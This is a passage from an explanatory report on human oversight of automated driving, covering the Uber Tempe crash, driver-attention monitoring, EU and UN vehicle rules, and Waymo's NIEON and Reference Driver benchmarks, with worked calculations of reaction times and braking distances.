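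3. **Constraint.** The operator must be watching the road whenever the software depends on her to brake.
4. **Requirement.** While the software is driving at more than 25 mph, the car shall sound an alarm within T seconds of the operator's gaze leaving the road.

The crash data can supply a value for T. The operator looked down 6 seconds before impact. By the NTSB's calculation, an attentive driver could have noticed Herzberg 3.9 seconds before impact, as the road straightened, and would have had 1.9 seconds in which to start braking fully. Braking therefore had to begin about 2 seconds before impact, which leaves 4 seconds for the alarm and the operator's reaction together. If R is the time she needs to look up, recognise a person and brake, then

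T + R ≤ 6 − 2 = 4 seconds

If R is 2.5 seconds, which an experiment would have to check, T can be at most 1.5 seconds. Testers could check whether the alarm meets this limit by having operators of different heights, some with glasses, look down at set moments by day and by night. The system might pass if the alarm goes off on time in at least 99 of 100 trials.

This requirement is testable, but it covers where operators look rather than whether they are paying attention. A person can face the road and think about something else, just as Bainbridge's operators could fill in a log without noticing the numbers. An alarm after 1.5 seconds would also sound when the operator used the tablet or took a long look in a mirror, and people learn to ignore alarms like that.

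An alert after 3 seconds of looking away would annoy operators less than one with a shorter limit. In Tempe, it would have sounded 3 seconds before impact, probably too late for the car to stop. But it would also have sounded about 23 minutes earlier, when the operator looked away for 26.5 seconds on the first loop. If a supervisor had received that alert and called the car in, Herzberg would have lived. The main benefit of monitoring may be detecting a habit of looking away, which requires someone to read the alerts.

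Bainbridge would probably have started with the software. For failures that develop within a few seconds, she wanted a reliable automatic response, whatever it cost. If that was impossible and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, she thought nobody should build the system. Uber's software gave its operator one second to respond. In STPA, a missing brake command from the software is another unsafe control action, and this would lead to a requirement that the software brake as hard as possible for anyone in the car's path. The analyst would also have to consider the danger of needless braking, which Uber had been trying to avoid. In the 18 months before the crash, other drivers had rear-ended its test cars 25 times, though the NTSB does not report whether needless braking caused any of these collisions.

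After the crash, Uber removed the one-second suppression, allowed braking to build up four times as fast, and kept the Volvo's own emergency braking switched on. It also updated the software to keep an object's earlier positions when its label changed and to account for jaywalking. Uber reported no increase in false alarms, but by then it was testing at no more than 25 mph on a one-mile loop.

### Driver monitoring and the Tesla recall

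Uber also put a second person back in each car and limited time in the driver's seat to four hours a shift. A new camera system sounded a chime and sent a report to a supervisor when the driver looked away for several seconds. The NTSB judged that these measures began to address the problem, but it had no figures on whether operators became more attentive. Uber expected to complete its safety management system by 2024, but it sold the division to Aurora, another self-driving company, in early 2021.

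The same problem affects ordinary drivers, who have no supervisor. Tesla's Autopilot steers and controls speed but requires the driver to keep watching. The NTSB found overreliance on automation in two Autopilot crashes, in Florida in 2016 and California in 2018. After the first, it asked six manufacturers to develop better ways to sense whether a driver is engaged. Tesla relied mainly on the force of the driver's hands on the steering wheel, which is a poor measure of where the driver is looking.

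In December 2023 Tesla recalled about two million cars in the United States after NHTSA concluded that Autopilot's controls might not be enough to prevent misuse. The remedy was a software update with more prominent alerts and further checks on the driver. In April 2024 NHTSA opened a review of whether the remedy was adequate, citing 20 crashes in cars that had received it. It also noted that owners had to opt in to part of the remedy and could reverse it. The crashes show that the update did not end the problem, but judging whether it reduced crashes would require the miles driven and the crash rate before the update.

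Since July 2026, the European Union has required every new car to have a system that warns a distracted driver. Above 50 km/h, the warning must come when the driver has looked away, for example down at a phone, for about 3.5 seconds. In the Tempe crash, that would have been 2.5 seconds before impact. An alert driver with quick reactions might have slowed the car a good deal, but probably not stopped it. The EU designed the rule for people who are driving and glance away briefly. A person who has stopped driving because the car does it well may take longer to recover.

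In a 2024 study of how drivers respond to such reminders, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a US research body funded by insurers, gave 14 people a Tesla with Autopilot for about a month each. Drivers learned to react before the reminders escalated, which the researchers took as proof that escalation changes behaviour. But they doubted that drivers were paying more attention to driving, because people could satisfy the system and go back to what they had been doing. The study was too small to show any effect on crashes.

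UN rules for driverless cars avoid the problem of inattentive supervisors by setting a standard for the car itself, based on how a careful human would drive.

### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Human supervision is also becoming a legal duty outside driving. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. These include many of the systems that help decide who gets a job, a loan or a place at a school. Cars come mostly under separate vehicle law. The overseer must be able to understand the system's limits, disregard its output and stop it, and must be enabled to "remain aware" of automation bias. The first duties for high-risk systems, originally due in August 2026, now start in December 2027.

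Article 14 names a finding from psychology, which is unusual for a statute, but only partly turns it into a requirement. The words "effectively" and "aware" would fail NASA's checklist because neither comes with a test. Technical standards are supposed to supply the detail. Awareness may also be the wrong thing to require. Half of the participants in the main evacuation experiment had watched the robot fail only minutes before and followed it anyway, and Uber's operator had been trained on the software's limitations.

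Article 14 goes further for systems that identify people remotely from a face or another bodily feature. Two competent people must usually confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it. This is similar to having the second operator that Uber removed from its test cars, except that each person has a definite decision to make, while a lookout only has to wait. The second check still won't help much if both people trust the system for the same reason.

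An overseer also has to remain able to do the job without the machine. Budzyń and colleagues (2025), in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*, studied four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help doctors spot growths during colonoscopies. When the same group of experienced doctors worked without AI, the share of examinations in which they found at least one precancerous growth fell from 28.4 per cent before its introduction to 22.4 per cent afterwards. The study was observational, so a change in patients or workload could account for part of the fall. But the fall is in the direction Bainbridge predicted, and the doctors had been using the AI for only a few months.

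## The "competent and careful human driver" in UN vehicle rules

Uber's test car depended on a person to watch it. UN rules for automated driving instead use a person as a benchmark, comparing the car's performance with what a good human driver would have done in its place.

The first of these rules, *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023), covers automated lane keeping systems, which steer and control speed on motorways and similar roads while the driver does something else. The regulation originally limited these systems to 60 km/h, and an amendment that took effect in January 2023 raised the limit to 130 km/h. The driver must stay available to take over on request. Unless something has seriously failed, the driver gets at least ten seconds to respond before the car starts to stop itself, whereas Uber's operator had one second to respond and received no signal.

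A carmaker needs a national authority's approval for each type of vehicle, and other countries that apply the regulation recognise that approval. To get approval, the carmaker must show that the system causes no "reasonably foreseeable and preventable" collisions. The regulation has specific rules for some situations. In all others, the system must perform at least as well as "a competent and careful human driver" could.

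Testing a car against a "competent and careful human driver" requires first specifying what that driver would do, and when. An annex provides two *behavioural reference models* for this purpose. These are computer models of how a person would act in a situation, used as a standard for assessing a machine. The models are only guidance, although the phrase "competent and careful human driver" is binding.

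### The two simulated drivers

The annex covers three situations on a motorway. In a cut-in, a car from the next lane moves in front of the automated car. In a cut-out, the car ahead changes lane and reveals a slower or stationary one. In the third situation, the car ahead brakes suddenly.

An assessor can simulate such an event with a model driver at the wheel. If the model driver avoids the collision, the event counts as preventable, and the automated car should avoid the collision too. If the model driver crashes, the event counts as unpreventable, although under the annex automated cars should still avoid some of these collisions.

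The regulation calls the models "performance model 1" and "performance model 2". More descriptive names would be the threshold model, which waits until the other car crosses a fixed line, and the anticipation model, which predicts where the other car is going. Their values for a cut-in on a dry road are:

| | Threshold model | Anticipation model |
|---|---|---|
| Starts to react when | the other car's centre is more than 0.375 m from the middle of its lane | the other car moves sideways on a course that could lead to a collision, and the gap is too short |
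| Time to perceive the risk | 0.4 s | no separate allowance |
| Delay before braking | 0.75 s | 0.75 s |
| Strongest braking | 0.774 g (7.6 m/s²) | 6 m/s² |
| Time to reach it | 0.6 s | about 0.5 s |
| How it brakes | fully, if the time to collision is under 2 s | in proportion to the risk, gently (up to 4 m/s²) if there is time |

The time to collision is the gap between the cars divided by the speed at which it is closing.

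Olleja, Markkula and Bärgman (2025) note in *Validation of human benchmark models for automated driving system approval* that the regulation does not explain where the threshold model's values came from. They point to a 2022 report by JAMA, the Japanese carmakers' association, for some of the background. An engineer who reads only the regulation can't tell whose reactions the 0.4 seconds represents, or whether it is an average or a good performance. NASA's written rationale should fill this gap. Researchers at the European Commission later developed the anticipation model. They argued that careful drivers ease off early to avoid emergencies, and that models which either brake hard or do nothing leave this out.

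The main text uses a competent and careful driver as the standard, but it describes the annex's models as "attentive" drivers. An attentive driver watches the road, but a careful driver may also slow down before there is any danger, which the threshold model never does.

### One cut-in worked through

Suppose an automated car is travelling at 30 m/s (108 km/h) on a dry motorway and a car ahead in the next lane is doing 20 m/s (72 km/h), so the gap closes at 10 m/s. The slower car starts to drift across at 1.5 m/s, a fairly abrupt lane change, and keeps its forward speed. The table shows what happens under the threshold model if the gap is 28 or 23 metres when the drift begins.

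| Seconds | Event | Gap, starting at 28 m | Gap, starting at 23 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Other car starts to drift | 28 m | 23 m |
| 0.25 | Other car is 0.375 m off centre | 25.5 m | 20.5 m |
| 0.65 | Model driver has perceived the risk | 21.5 m | 16.5 m |
| 1.4 | Braking begins | 14 m | 9 m |
| 2.0 | Braking reaches full strength | 8.5 m | 3.5 m |
| 2.7 | | 4.9 m | Collision |
| 3.0 | Speeds are equal | 4.5 m | |

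When braking begins, the time to collision is 1.4 seconds for the 28-metre cut-in and 0.9 seconds for the 23-metre cut-in. Both are under 2 seconds, so the model driver brakes fully. The 28-metre cut-in is preventable because full braking avoids a collision. In the 23-metre case, the car hits the other car while travelling about 10 km/h faster, so that cut-in is unpreventable.

A short formula gives the boundary. While braking builds up over 0.6 seconds, the car loses about as much ground as it would if full braking started 0.3 seconds late. With a closing speed v and full braking a, the gap the model driver needs when the other car passes the 0.375-metre mark is therefore roughly

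D = v × (0.4 + 0.75 + 0.3) + v² / 2a

At 10 m/s this is about 21 metres. More than two thirds of it comes from the delays, so the verdict depends more on assumptions about human reactions than on the brakes.

The collision in the 23-metre cut-in is preventable under the anticipation model, even though it is unpreventable under the other official model of a competent and careful driver. The anticipation model's 0.75-second delay starts as soon as the other car begins to drift, so the modelled driver brakes with 15.5 metres left. That is enough even for gentle braking at 4 m/s², which needs about 14 metres.

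For many cut-ins an assessor does not need either model, because the regulation has a binding formula. The system must avoid a collision with a car that keeps a steady, lower speed if the time to collision satisfies

TTC > v / (2 × 6 m/s²) + 0.35 s

at the moment when the other car's front tyre is 0.3 metres over the lane marking. The other car's sideways movement must also have been visible for at least 0.72 seconds before that. The formula describes a car that brakes at 6 m/s² after a delay of 0.35 seconds. At a closing speed of 10 m/s the limit is 1.18 seconds.

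In the 23-metre example, with lanes 3.5 metres wide and cars 1.8 metres wide, the time to collision at that moment is about 1.5 seconds. The automated car must therefore avoid a crash that would count as unavoidable under the threshold model. The reverse can happen if the other car drifts slowly. At 0.5 m/s from a gap of 33 metres, the time to collision at the reference point is only 1.0 second, so the formula does not apply, but the driver in the threshold model would stop in time. The human benchmark then affects what the carmaker must achieve.

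Carmakers and governments both had a stake in where this line was drawn. According to the document list in GlobalAutoRegs' *UN Regulation No. 157*, Germany submitted a paper in February 2020, before the regulation existed, on the reasons for the cut-in requirement. Two days later, the international carmakers' association OICA submitted one on the criteria for avoiding a collision.

### How people brake in near-crashes

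The two models describe how people drive, so researchers can check them against real driving. The Commission's researchers had compared them with drone footage of ordinary motorway traffic, which contains few emergencies. Olleja and colleagues used near-crashes instead.

Their data came from SHRP2, an American project that put cameras, radar and other sensors in the cars of more than 3,000 volunteers. An earlier study had found 682 near-crashes and three crashes involving cut-ins in the SHRP2 data. It reviewed 209 of the near-crashes and kept 51, leaving out those in which the driver steered instead of braking, was distracted or was in slow traffic. Olleja and colleagues dropped 13 more, mostly because the video was too poor to reconstruct the event, leaving 38.

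For each event, they reconstructed the path of the other car from the video. They then deleted the human driver's braking, so that the volunteer's car kept a constant speed, and let each model take over and brake according to its rules. With no braking at all, 24 of the 38 events ended in a crash.

| | Threshold model | Anticipation model |
|---|---|---|
| Braked earlier than the person | 7 | 28 |
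| Braked later than the person | 27 | 10 |
| Did not brake | 4 | 0 |
| Median difference from the person | 0.5 s later | 0.7 s earlier |
| Crashes | 3 | 0 |

None of the four events in which the threshold model failed to brake ended in a crash. In its three crashes, the model braked late and the other car was moving sideways relatively fast. The model responds only to how far the other car has strayed from the middle of its lane, and it takes 1.15 seconds to respond however sharply the car swerves, whereas earlier research on rear-end crashes found that people respond faster in more urgent situations. Most of the SHRP2 drivers also used earlier cues. In 63 per cent of the events they braked while the other car was still entirely in its own lane, compared with 35 per cent for the threshold model.

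The anticipation model has the opposite fault of reacting too soon. In five events it braked more than two seconds before the person did, and in one it braked for a car still two lanes away. In the drone recordings it had often reacted to cars that never left their lane. A car that did this on a real motorway might annoy its occupants and surprise the driver behind, a danger Uber had also worried about.

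The sample is small, with only 38 events, all of them cut-ins on American roads. The crash comparison also favours the human drivers, because the researchers chose events in which the driver had not crashed. That probably matters little, since only three of the original 685 events were crashes. The timing of the human response may be a more serious problem. The researchers counted a response from the moment deceleration first reached 0.2 m/s², which a driver can produce by lifting a foot off the accelerator. This definition could explain part of the threshold model's half-second lag, but not its three crashes.

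Two thirds of the volunteers were under 35, and a third were under 25. In a preprint of the study, Olleja, Markkula and Bärgman (2024) judged them to be closer to average or worse drivers than to competent and careful ones. If so, a model of a competent and careful driver should brake earlier than they did, which makes the threshold model's late braking harder to defend.

A competent driver, in the ordinary sense, avoids crashes that other people avoid. The preprint concluded that the threshold model seemed neither competent nor careful, and that the anticipation model might be too careful. A standard that is too weak may let regulators approve a car that has crashes ordinary drivers would have prevented. If the standard is too strict, carmakers have to do better than any human could, which costs them money and may lead to needless braking but does not obviously make the roads less safe.

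Olleja and colleagues did revise one conclusion from their preprint, that an automated car should generally brake neither earlier nor later than the human benchmark. In the published version, they accepted that it might do either and still be safe, because it can also avoid a collision by steering. They now ask only that assessors thoroughly discuss any departure from human timing. For the models, they recommend adding a measure of urgency, such as the other car's sideways speed, and testing the revised models on crashes as well as near-crashes.

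Better braking times would still leave out much of what "careful" means. A driver who tailgates or forces others to brake is not careful, even if they never crash. Reddy, Nassif and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Universal Evaluation Model for Careful and Competent Autonomous Driving*, object that simulated tests of automated cars focus on avoiding collisions and neglect overall driving quality. Other clauses of Regulation 157 cover some of this, for example by setting minimum following distances and requiring the system to anticipate other road users' actions.

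### The rules of June 2026

Regulation 157 applies to cars that keep to motorways and have a driver on board. In June 2026 the UN's vehicle standards forum adopted rules for automated driving in general, including vehicles with no driver's controls. The forum adopted two texts because countries certify vehicles differently. UN Regulation No. 185 is for countries that use the kind of approval described above, and Global Technical Regulation No. 26 gives other countries common rules to build on. China, for instance, told the forum's working group that its national regulation would follow the global text and add detail, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026).

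The January draft keeps the human benchmark. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems* (2026) describes the draft's central principle as freedom from unreasonable safety risk and performance at least at the level of a competent and careful human driver. The method of proof is different, however. GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026) records an explanation by Japan's representative, who co-chaired the drafting group, that the rules rely less on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria than on other means.

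- **A safety case.** The manufacturer has to cover all of the driving, with evidence from simulation, test tracks and public roads, and show that its simulations are credible.
- **A safety management system.** The manufacturer needs the kind that Uber had yet to finish after the Tempe crash. It must cover the driving system's whole life, and auditors check it.
- **In-service monitoring.** The manufacturer has to track how its vehicles perform on the road and report on it. The vehicles must record safety-relevant data.

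The change is one of degree, because Regulation 157 already requires a manufacturer to document its safety reasoning and an authority to audit it, and defines unreasonable risk by comparison with a competently and carefully driven car. But Regulation 157 also includes a binding formula and model drivers that the authority can use in calculations.

Regulation 185 is not yet in force. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* reported in June that the rules would take effect in about a month, but the United Nations (2026) legal notice of 30 July still calls the regulation a draft and gives countries six months to object. It will become law at the end of January 2027 unless more than a fifth of them object.

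### What the assessor has to decide

The main advantage of a safety case is that it can cover more situations than the model drivers of Regulation 157, which handle three motorway situations and can only brake. A driverless taxi also meets pedestrians, roadworks and drivers who wave it through a junction, and nobody has a validated model of a careful human for every such case. A safety case can use whatever evidence suits each one. It can also incorporate better research without a change to the law, whereas a government that wanted to correct the 0.4 seconds in Regulation 157 would have to negotiate an amendment. Monitoring may also reveal mistakes that testing missed, although only after the vehicles are on the road.

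In return, the assessor has to make judgements that would be built into a fixed model, such as whether a competent and careful driver means the average attentive motorist or a very good one, and how large a simulated sample is enough. The disagreement over the 23-metre cut-in shows how much can depend on these choices. Two manufacturers could both pass using different simulated humans, yet have cars that behave differently in the same emergency.

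Inconsistency between countries is another risk, because an approval granted in one country counts in others. During the drafting, Switzerland asked whether the competence rules for approval authorities would also apply to authorities that only receive another country's approval. The United Kingdom's representative said they would apply only to authorities that grant approvals. A country may therefore have to accept a safety case that its own officials are not equipped to check, and manufacturers have some reason to apply to the authority that asks the easiest questions.

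The drafters are writing guidance to narrow these differences. GlobalAutoRegs' *Draft Guidance and Interpretation Document for the ADS Regulations* describes a table that sets explanations and examples beside the legal text. The guidance also covers how to structure a safety case and which events a manufacturer must report. If authorities follow it closely, some of the fixed criteria may return in practice without a vote.

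Even the question of whom the car must protect is partly open. In May 2026 an expert from Sentient Futures proposed counting animals as "other road users". The draft already listed animal behaviours that a system should handle. Some experts asked whether the change would oblige cars to respond to insects, and the group put off the question.

The new rules leave room for a manufacturer to submit its own model of the careful driver. Waymo, for example, has published models of how people avoid crashes, and Olleja and colleagues suggest one of them as a candidate for future benchmarks. An assessor who receives such a model has to evaluate the simulated driver before using it to evaluate the car.

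## Waymo's models of how people avoid crashes

A manufacturer that wants to show an assessor what a careful person would have done needs a model of that person. Waymo, which has carried passengers in driverless taxis in Arizona since 2020, has built two such models. The company was using models of this kind before the UN rules of 2026. *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020) describes tests that compare its software with a simulated driver based on data from real drivers.

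### When to start the clock

In a laboratory test, a volunteer is told to brake when a light comes on, and the reaction time is the time between the light coming on and the volunteer pressing the pedal. A much-cited review from 2000 turned results like these into standard reaction times for drivers: about 0.7 seconds for an expected event, 1.25 seconds for an unexpected one, and 1.5 seconds for something that suddenly enters their path.

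*Modeling Road User Response Timing in Naturalistic Traffic Conflicts* (Engström, Liu and colleagues, 2022) gives two reasons why such figures don't apply to real traffic. One is that people respond faster when they have less time. Across published experiments in which a car ahead braked, average response times ranged from 0.5 to 1.5 seconds, and the time gap between the two cars explained 88 per cent of the variation. A fixed response time is therefore too long for sudden events and too short for gradual ones. The threshold model in UN Regulation 157 has this fault.

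The other reason is that danger in traffic often begins without a signal. Suppose a car approaches a junction from a side road, where it has to give way. The driver on the main road has been able to see it for several seconds. The car becomes dangerous when it should be slowing down but keeps going at the same speed, so no change in its motion marks the moment. Even a brake light may not count as a signal, because a driver following another car towards a red light expects it to brake and may already be slowing down.

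Engström and colleagues, who worked at Waymo, measure a driver's response time from the moment the evidence begins to contradict what the driver expected. In their account, surprising evidence shifts the driver's belief about what will happen next, and the driver brakes or swerves once that belief crosses a threshold. Lowering the threshold makes the driver respond faster but overreact to harmless events, while raising it means the driver may respond too late.

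To apply this, an analyst studies a recording and marks where the surprising evidence starts and ends, following written rules for each type of conflict. The interval between the two marks is the ramp-up time, and the model makes the response time a straight-line function of it:

response time = a + b × ramp-up time

With invented values of a = 0.4 seconds and b = 0.6, a driver would respond in 0.7 seconds to hard braking that takes 0.5 seconds to become clear, and in 2.2 seconds to a slow drift that takes 3 seconds to become clear.

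The team fitted the line to rear-end crashes and near-crashes from SHRP2, the American recordings that Olleja and colleagues also used. They argue that the framework applies in principle to any conflict, but a child running out from behind a van is very different from a rear-end conflict. The result also depends on where the analyst puts the marks. In *Measuring Surprise in the Wild*, Dinparastdjadid, Supeene and Engström (2023) tried to remove this dependence on the analyst. They used a neural network trained on real traffic to predict where vehicles would go, and measured how unlikely the actual movement was under its predictions. They demonstrated this on two events recorded by Waymo cars, which shows that the idea can work but not how often it fails.

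### NIEON as an acceptance criterion

Waymo's first model is NIEON, short for "non-impaired, eyes on the conflict". It combines this response timing, fitted to drivers who were looking at the road, with a separate model of how people brake and swerve. Waymo's *Benchmarking AV Safety* describes NIEON as an always attentive driver who doesn't exist in the human population, but the underlying definition only requires that the driver looks through the windscreen towards the road ahead and is neither sleepy nor intoxicated. Like the gaze alarm for Uber's operators, this definition covers where people look but not what they are thinking about, so the data may include drivers whose minds had wandered.

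In another respect, NIEON is better than any person could be. The simulation tries braking alone, swerving left and swerving right, and counts only the best result, while a human driver has to pick one without knowing the outcome.

*Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (Kusano, Beatty and colleagues, 2022) explains how Waymo turned NIEON into an acceptance criterion. The tests cover only conflicts that another road user starts. Engineers group these by the type of conflict and by who else is involved, so that good results with cars can't hide bad results with cyclists. In every group, Waymo's software must have no more collisions than NIEON and no more events likely to cause serious injury. It must also meet both conditions for all vehicles combined, and for all pedestrians and cyclists combined.

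A collision between vehicles counts as a serious-injury event if the predicted probability of serious injury is at least 5 per cent. The threshold is 10 per cent for cyclists, motorcyclists and adult pedestrians, and 1.5 per cent for child pedestrians. It is lower for children because the injury data did not separate them from adults and a child is more likely to be hit by the low front of the car.

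Waymo can make the test harder or easier by changing *a*, the fixed part of the response time, which is roughly like choosing a faster or slower percentile of human drivers. The company models a faster driver for conflicts with pedestrians and cyclists than for conflicts with vehicles, and Kusano and colleagues report that it keeps making both standards stricter.

The engineers concentrate on moderately difficult conflicts, because a conflict that NIEON always or never avoids reveals little about the software. They also add scenarios when the service expands. Waymo's cars had recorded eight to nine times as many pedestrians in San Francisco and central Phoenix as in suburban Chandler, Arizona, so the new scenarios included a person jumping from the back of a double-parked truck. Before each launch, testers repeat about 70 scenarios on a track with soft dummies to check that the real car doesn't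 collide more often than the simulated one.

The scenarios are not weighted by how often they occur, so a pass cannot be converted into a crash rate. Waymo treats a pass as one of several conditions for putting a car on the road without a driver.

### Sixteen conflicts from fatal crashes

In *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System*, Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues (2026) compared Waymo's software with NIEON on reconstructions of real crashes. They started from ten years of fatal crashes in Chandler, within the area where Waymo's taxis ran. In a simulation, the software replaced a driver who had to respond to someone else's mistake. They left out crashes in which another vehicle would have hit the Waymo car from behind.

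Some of the simulated trips never became dangerous, because the software had already slowed down or kept its distance. The team excluded these too, since they contained nothing to respond to, which left 16 conflicts. For each one, the team ran the simulation again with NIEON responding in place of the software. These reruns kept the Waymo car's driving up to the point where NIEON took over.

| | Waymo's software | NIEON |
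|---|---|---|
| Collisions avoided | 12 of 16 (75%) | 10 of 16 (62.5%) |
| Reduction in serious injury risk | 93% | 84% |

NIEON made five of the six collisions it didn't avoid less severe. Scanlon and colleagues also report that the software reduced injury risk compared with NIEON in every event. That can't be true of every event, because the software avoided 12 of the 16 collisions and NIEON avoided 10, so they must both have avoided at least six of the same ones, leaving no difference in injury risk. They presumably mean that the software's injury risk was never higher than NIEON's.

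If so, the difference in collisions is two crashes that the software avoided and NIEON did not. Two coin tosses come up the same way half the time, so this is weak evidence that the software avoids more collisions in general. Waymo also released the same percentages before the paper, in 2022, for the software it had then, so we can learn little from them about the cars it runs in 2026.

Because NIEON starts from the Waymo car's own approach to a conflict, it also benefits from any caution in that approach, which makes the comparison a stricter test of the software. But the comparison can't show whether the software gets into conflicts that a careful person would have avoided. This is a large omission, because in Waymo's earlier study of the Chandler crashes, the software prevented more than half of the potentially avoidable ones without any urgent manoeuvre, for example by slowing to let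 an oncoming car turn left. A careful human might have done the same, but comparing the software with NIEON can't tell us whether they would.

### The Reference Driver

Waymo developed its second model with Delft University of Technology, and *Nature Communications* published the work in June 2026. *Active inference as a model of collision avoidance behavior in human drivers* (Schumann, Engström and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated driver that decides when to respond, chooses what to do, and changes its plan if the situation develops unexpectedly. Waymo calls it the Reference Driver, or ReD, and uses it to assess how well its cars avoid crashes.

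The theory behind the model, active inference, comes from neuroscience. It holds that living things act to keep observing what they expect and prefer. A driver, for example, expects to stay on the road, make progress and not hit anything. The model applies the theory in steps of 0.2 seconds.

The simulated driver first has to perceive the other car. It isn't given the car's distance and speed. It works from the angle the car takes up in its field of view and from how fast that angle grows, which psychologists call *looming*. For a car of width w at distance d, closing at speed v, the angle grows at a rate of about

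wv / d²

The driver in the model can't detect that the car ahead is getting closer if its visual angle grows by less than 0.00215 radians a second. The cars are 1.72 metres wide, so at a distance of d metres, the slowest closing speed the driver can notice is d²/800 metres per second. That is 2 m/s at 40 metres and 8 m/s at 80 metres. This is one reason people are slow to notice that a distant car has braked.

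Next, the driver predicts what the other car will do. The model keeps 75 guesses about the car's position and motion and projects each of them 6 seconds ahead, with some random steering and braking. If it treated every physically possible path as equally believable, it would flinch at every oncoming car. It therefore weights each path by how lawful it is:

weight of a path ∝ physical likelihood × compliance with traffic norms

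The model gives more weight to a path on which the oncoming car stays in its lane than to one on which it crosses the line. Once the other car has broken a norm, the model stops favoring paths on which that car follows the norms and gives more weight to the dangerous ones.

The driver then checks its current plan against these predictions. The plan's score falls if it leads to a collision, leaves the lane or the road, loses speed, or needs harsh braking or steering. The surprise at each step, ε, is the gap between the best possible score and the score the driver now expects. The model adds these up:

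E(now) = E(one step ago) + λε

When E reaches 1, the driver drops its plan. If λε were 0.25 at every step, E would reach 1 in four steps, or 0.8 seconds. If the danger were twice as bad, it would take 0.4 seconds. The constant λ sets how quickly the driver responds to a given amount of danger.

Finally, the driver chooses a new manoeuvre. It tries 100 random plans, keeps the best ten, generates 100 more that resemble them, and repeats this for ten rounds. The search is deliberately limited because people can't consider every option either. The driver also needs 0.2 seconds to move its foot between pedals. If the new plan doesn't remove the danger, surprise builds up again and the driver replans.

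In one run, the driver was following another car at 15 m/s (54 km/h), 1.5 seconds behind, when that car braked hard. The driver needed 0.6 seconds to perceive the braking, another 0.6 seconds for the surprise to reach the threshold, and 0.2 seconds to move its foot, so its car began to slow after 1.4 seconds.

### How closely it matches people

The team adjusted 13 of the model's parameters by hand until it behaved like people in two scenarios, then tested it on a third with the same settings.

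| Scenario | Role | Human data |
|---|---|---|
| Car ahead brakes suddenly | Fitting | Earlier studies of braking, including real driving in the US and Africa |
| Oncoming car crosses into the driver's lane | Fitting | Simulator at the University of Leeds, 21 or 22 responses for each of three versions |
| Car turns right into the driver's lane without giving way | Test | Simulator in Guelph, Canada, 26 responses for each of two versions |

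For the car that brakes, the model matched the known pattern that people respond later when the gap is longer and brake harder when the danger is more urgent.

In the Leeds experiment, reported in *Looking for an out* (Johnson, Engström and colleagues, 2025), volunteers faced the more demanding case of an oncoming car, which cut across at a steep, medium or shallow angle. Most escaped the steep version by steering towards the opposite lane and the shallow one by steering towards the shoulder. In the medium version the car came straight at them, and most crashed. They had as much time as in the other versions, so the researchers attribute the crashes to uncertainty about where the car would go next. Volunteers typically responded about 3.5 to 4.5 seconds after the car began to cross. *Benchmarking Driver Responses in Head-On Conflicts* (2026) describes a similar pattern in head-on emergencies,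 where drivers see the danger but wait before responding.

The model reproduced most of this. It crashed in 82 per cent of the medium runs and 6 per cent of the shallow ones, and its median response times were close to the human ones overall. In the shallow runs, though, it typically steered at least half a second later than people did.

The Guelph scenario is the better evidence, because nobody tuned the model's parameters to it. In one version, the other car pulled out from a standstill about 4 seconds before the driver would arrive. In the other, it came round the corner without stopping and left much less time. Like people, the model avoided most collisions in the first version and often crashed in the second. Its median response times were generally within 0.2 seconds of people's. It crashed slightly less often than people in the second version, perhaps because about a tenth of the volunteers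 hit the car without visibly reacting and the model doesn't simulate distraction.

The test was not completely blind. The parameters stayed the same, but the team wrote the relevant traffic norms into each scenario separately, and here it had to include the rule that a turning car gives way. When Schumann and colleagues ran the model without its bias towards lawful behaviour, it responded sooner and avoided nearly every collision in this scenario. The match with human crash rates therefore depended on a hand-coded norm.

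### Typical drivers and careful ones

Waymo presents ReD as a benchmark for a "careful, competent human driver", which is close to the legal standard in the UN rules. The paper instead aims to reproduce what ordinary volunteers do, including their crashes. When the team let the model consider ten times as many plans, its crash rate in the medium version fell from 82 to 52 per cent. The team kept the more limited planner because it was more like people.

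That choice was right for a psychological model, but it is less obviously right for a safety standard. Software could crash in four out of five medium incursions and still equal this benchmark. That may be fair if even good drivers can't avoid the other car. But the volunteers weren't selected for being careful, and Olleja and colleagues had the same worry about treating SHRP2 drivers as a standard of competence. Somebody still has to decide how much better than typical the benchmark should be, as Waymo does openly for NIEON when it sets the response time.

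Waymo also sets the benchmark for its own product, choosing the simulated driver's response time, the scenarios, the injury thresholds and the simulator. ReD has a similar adjustable setting, λ. Schumann and colleagues found that moderate changes to λ could shift the model's fit to human response times on the order of seconds, and that the collision penalty also needed fine tuning. A company under commercial pressure could make the simulated driver respond slightly more slowly so that its product passes more easily. Nothing in these papers suggests that Waymo has done so, but an outsider would need the settings from every round of testing to rule it out.

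Kusano and colleagues at Waymo respond that NIEON is a demanding standard because no real driver is always attentive, and that it removed 84 per cent of the serious injury risk in the reconstructed crashes. They also point to the other safety methods a new release has to satisfy. Waymo also says it is working with researchers, regulators and standards bodies such as SAE, the engineering society that published the Chandler study, to agree on how to use these models. An agreed model would address much of the objection, provided somebody other than the manufacturer sets its parameters.

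### Norms and the driving before a conflict

Waymo also describes ReD as fully automated, without "manual, hand-coded rules and human annotations". This is true of the annotations, since ReD doesn't need an analyst to mark where the surprise begins, as NIEON does. But the published model's norms were coded by hand. To save computation, Schumann and colleagues coded only the norms that mattered in each scenario, such as staying in lane or giving way. They think a general version that draws on map data is feasible, but they did not build it.

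A general version would have to account for local traffic rules and norms as well as maps. Drivers may turn right on a red light in much of North America but not in most of Europe. The authors acknowledge having tested the model only on scenarios from English-speaking countries, and that what people expect of each other and consider acceptable may differ elsewhere. Since the model crashes more when it trusts other drivers more, using the wrong norm for a city would make the benchmark there too easy or too hard.

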